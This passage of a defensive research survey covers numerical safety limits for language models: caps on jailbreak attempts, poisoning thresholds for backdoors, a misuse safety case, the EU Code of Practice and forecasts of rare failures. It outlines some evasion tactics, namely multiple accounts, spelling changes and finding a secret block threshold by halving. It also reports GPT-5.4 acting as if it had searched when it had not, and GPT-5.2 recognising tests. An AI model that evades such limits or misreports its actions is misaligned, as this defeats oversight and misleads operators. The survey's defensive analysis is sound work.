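Using several criteria matters, because Qwen2.5 7B met the limit on the gap on TruthfulQA but still lost too much accuracy.

The test needs too many questions to run inside a live conversation. Even with 500 questions, Shnaidman's 95% interval for one large gap ran from 0.598 to 0.672, which is wider than the tolerance of ±0.025. Operators could instead run the test before release to choose a reset procedure, then apply that procedure whenever the alarm sounds.

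### Caps on attempts

The power law for repeated attempts can be turned around to give a cap. If $n$ attempts break a share $\text{ASR}(n)$ of requests, the number of attempts that breaks a share $s$ is

$$N = n\left(\frac{1-\text{ASR}(n)}{1-s}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

Feng and colleagues released software that makes this kind of estimate. In the earlier example, 100 attempts broke 40% of requests and $\alpha$ was 0.4. To hold the success rate to 20%, the operator would have to cap attempts at about 49.

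An attacker with ten accounts gets about 490 attempts, enough to break 68% of requests. To hold that attacker to 20% of requests, the operator would have to cap each account at about five attempts, which would block many ordinary users who reword a question. Identity checks that make new accounts harder to get may therefore work better than a lower cap.

The operator also has to recognise repeated attempts, and random changes to spelling can make each one look like a new request. Counting all refused requests on an account may therefore work better than counting repeats. Even if well enforced, a cap of 20 attempts would hinder Best-of-N far more than ReNeLLM, which averaged about four calls per request, and would hardly affect an attacker who searches on a private copy of the model.

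Attacks and defences can change rank as attempts increase, so a comparison at one attempt could favour the wrong model. A buyer should compare models at the number of attempts a real attacker is likely to have. If the cap is 49 attempts per account and an attacker can plausibly get ten accounts, that number is 490.

Feng and colleagues suggest that such estimates don't need very large tests. In a simulation with 159 requests, 50 attempts at each gave nearly the same estimates of the curve's parameters as 1,000 attempts. But the simulated requests followed the Beta distribution that the method assumes. Feng and colleagues also warn that the fitted numbers describe one set of requests under one attack and may change if the requests do. If Biroli is right that the exponent rises, a cap based on a constant exponent will be too high when the acceptable success rate is above the measured one.

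### Screening training data

Screening rules should limit the number of poisoned documents as well as their share, since Souly and colleagues found that about 250 were enough for their attack at every model size they tested. A rule that accepts at most one poisoned document in a million would allow 1,000 in a training set of a billion documents, about four times as many as the attack needed.

Random checks would probably miss so few poisoned documents. Reading a million documents chosen at random from a billion would turn up at least one of 250 poisoned ones only 22% of the time. A filter that caught 99% of poisoned documents would help much more, because the attacker would have to submit about 25,000 to get 250 through. Fine-tuning data needs even closer inspection, since one backdoor became reliable with 15 or fewer poisoned examples.

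Some behaviours take far more poisoned data to plant than others, so a developer should base the limit on the dangerous behaviour that takes the least. The poisoned share of the training data still matters for detection, because it affects how well a backdoor stays hidden.

### Published safety cases and rules

A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) wrote one for a hypothetical AI assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm. Their safety case connects a curve of attacker effort to decisions about bans and response times more directly than most published work.

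The developer in the example pays a red team, a group of people who try to get around the safeguards. For each member, the developer plots the number of harmful requests fulfilled against the time spent. It doesn't ban anyone during this test, because constant bans would make the results erratic. Instead, it tells members when they would have been banned and adds time to their score. A separate team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account.

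The next step converts the extra time into risk. Let $Q$ be the number of requests per day that a user could make without safeguards, and $E(r)$ the time needed to evade the safeguards for $r$ requests. Then

$$p_{\text{with}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right)=p_{\text{without}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

where $p$ is the chance of causing the harm after a given time. Suppose a user could make 10 requests a day without safeguards and wants to make 30. If jailbreaking takes 15 days and six bans cost two days each, the user needs 30 days to get as far as three days would have taken them. The expected annual harm is

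$$aD\int_0^\infty p(t)f(t)\,dt$$

where $a$ is the number of people who try each year, $D$ is the damage if one succeeds, and $f(t)$ describes how long they are willing to keep trying. Safeguards can therefore prevent most of the harm even if every request succeeds eventually, as long as few people are willing to spend a month on it.

The example developer commits to fixing a dangerous deployment within one month. Clymer and colleagues call that figure arbitrary, but they check it with a simulation in which a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats all the safeguards. In the simulation, risk takes three months to cross the acceptable level because users need time to make progress, so one month is soon enough. If a jailbreak let someone cause harm within days, one month would be much too slow.

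The account rules contain no such calculation. The developer suspends users who repeatedly make suspicious requests, then warns and bans those who continue, and reports the worst cases to the authorities. The safety case doesn't give a number for "repeatedly". The developer is hypothetical, so these rules don't show what real companies do. The simulation has other weaknesses, including its assumption that a public jailbreak wouldn't encourage more people to try.

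The European Union's Code of Practice is voluntary. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the European Commission released it on 10 July 2025 to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act. The part covering the most advanced models, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, says that companies that sign must make their safeguards "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaking and hostile fine-tuning.

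The Code also requires companies to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, to allow for weak testing, past errors in similar assessments and attackers getting around the safeguards. Testers must be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the people likely to misuse it, and they must consider how likely the safeguards are to become less effective. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most of these evaluations.

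These requirements fit the evidence on attacker budgets and combined attacks, but they let each company choose the numbers. The rules on margins and testing don't cap attempts, rounds or examples, and don't require a company to publish a failure curve. Neither the Code nor the example safety case derives a numerical limit from measurements of a deployed model. The one-month response time comes closest, but Clymer and colleagues checked it only against a simulated curve with invented inputs.

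### Forecasting failures too rare to test

An alarm is most useful before the first serious failure. But a company might test a model on thousands of queries and then receive billions, so its tests can miss rare failures. If a test finds no failures in $n$ independent queries, the true failure rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ at the 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 at that level therefore takes about 30,000 queries without a failure.

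Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to get more information from each query by estimating its elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 responses will look safe in most tests, but it is closer to failure than a query that never produces one.

The method converts each query's failure probability $p$ to a score, $-\log(-\log p)$. For the ten highest scores in a test, it fits a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher. Extending the line forecasts the worst query in a larger deployment. The line implies that the worst query's negative log-probability falls as a power of the number of queries. In the invented example below, it halves each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

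| Number of queries | Negative log-probability | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 2.3 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 1.15 | 32% |

An operator who wants to act before any query works more than 10% of the time has until about the 10,000th query, even though a test of 1,000 queries would suggest that the worst one rarely works. Jones and colleagues suggest using this kind of forecast during deployment, with the highest probability seen so far as a live measure of risk.

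The forecasting method was tested on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using several Claude 3 and 3.5 models. When forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of its forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the settings tested, 72% were. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on a bell curve.

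Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked whether each contained a key term. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would work more than half the time. The method assumes that the test queries and the later ones come from the same source, and that attackers don't adapt to the model.

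### When the test set lacks the worst queries

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show that the forecast can be too low even when the line fits well. This happens when a rare kind of query is much more dangerous than the rest and doesn't appear in the test, because the line then describes only the safer queries.

A test of this forecast used real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the chance that a response began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60, so an alarm based on it would have sounded far too late.

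Schwarzer and Niekum divide the forecast error into three parts. The first is noise from having only a few high scores. It tends to make the forecast too high, and more data can reduce it. The second comes from the shape of the tail, since a straight line overestimates the risk if scores grow more slowly than expected and underestimates it if they grow faster. The third comes from kinds of query missing from the data, which extending the line can't reveal.

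To solve this, they repeatedly split the training queries into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, and train the model so that its results on the first predict its worst results on the second. They use a query's training signal only when it lowers that query's risk, which discourages the model from becoming predictable by becoming more dangerous. In a game where a model has to protect a password, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version reduced it by a median factor of 3.3.

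The training still depends on the queries developers have. It can make a known kind of rare failure easier to forecast, but it offers no clear protection against an attack nobody has thought of. Developers would also have to repeat the forecasts on each new model, because the training changes the curve they measure.

### Finding rare failures with fewer samples

Testers can also make failures more common and then correct for the increase. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses steering to create an unsafe version of a model, samples its answers and reweights them. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as one-thousandth of a failure. The paper reports that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 answers sampled from the original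 model would contain no failure 95% of the time.

This works for one query at a time, so it doesn't show how often dangerous queries will arrive. Schwarzer and Niekum also point out that deliberately causing many severe failures could be dangerous, even in a test. That is a greater concern for agents that can act on real systems than for a chatbot that only writes text.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate how often rare behaviour occurs across many prompts. They start with random prompts, keep those that produce the most extreme responses, and create variations of the ones they kept. Repeating this breaks one tiny probability into several larger ones. If two rounds each keep the top 10%, and 30% of the final group reaches the target, the estimate is

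$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.003$$

or 0.3%. The researchers applied the method to ten open models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, looking for wasteful behaviour such as extremely long answers. It needed as few as 200 evaluations. But the prompts came from random points in another model's internal representation of words, and the estimates varied substantially with the choice of that model. Eshra and colleagues say that the results allow controlled comparisons between models and are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

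### Forecasts from real conversations

OpenAI tested forecasts of misbehaviour against real use in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took conversations with an earlier model, had a new model write the next reply, and used an AI grader to count several kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they checked the forecasts by running the same grader on conversations with the new model. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series deployments.

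The simulation's forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For disallowed content, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a test made of prompts that had caused problems before. A failure rate on prompts chosen to be difficult is therefore a poor guide to how often a model will fail in ordinary use, though it may still show how the model responds to an attacker.

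The simulation also produced some large errors. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had carried out a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real system, some of which they have since fixed. For GPT-5.4, assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model was about as accurate overall as the simulation.

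A simulation of a million conversations will usually miss very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing. The method also uses last month's conversations to forecast how a model will behave with its usual mix of users, so it can miss failures caused by a technique that attackers start using later.

### Limits that go out of date

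A limit can become too high even if the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that the typical rate of misbehaviour varied more within a single deployment than from one model to the next, though changes to the system's instructions may explain part of this. An alarm set on release day could therefore be badly calibrated a few weeks later.

The original measurement may also be wrong if the model can tell that it is being tested. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour, it labelled at least 98.9% of the records from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of those from real conversations. This doesn't prove that the model behaved differently in the tests, but if it did, a limit based on them would be too loose.

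Attackers will also adapt to a limit. If they know that a system blocks prompts with more than 36 harmful examples, they can use 36 and add another attack. Keeping the limit secret helps only a little, because an attacker who can tell when the system blocks a prompt can find any limit between 1 and 1,000 in about ten tries by halving the range each time.

In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, the developer deals with this by keeping the red team working after release. It also pays for reports of new jailbreaks and buys jailbreaks on black markets if a novice could afford them. This gives the developer new points on the curve as attackers improve, but it can react only to attacks that someone has found. The EU Code requires companies to state the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate their safety argument. For a limit on harmful examples, those conditions would include a new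 model version, a longer context and any second attack that raises the log-odds by more than the margin allows.
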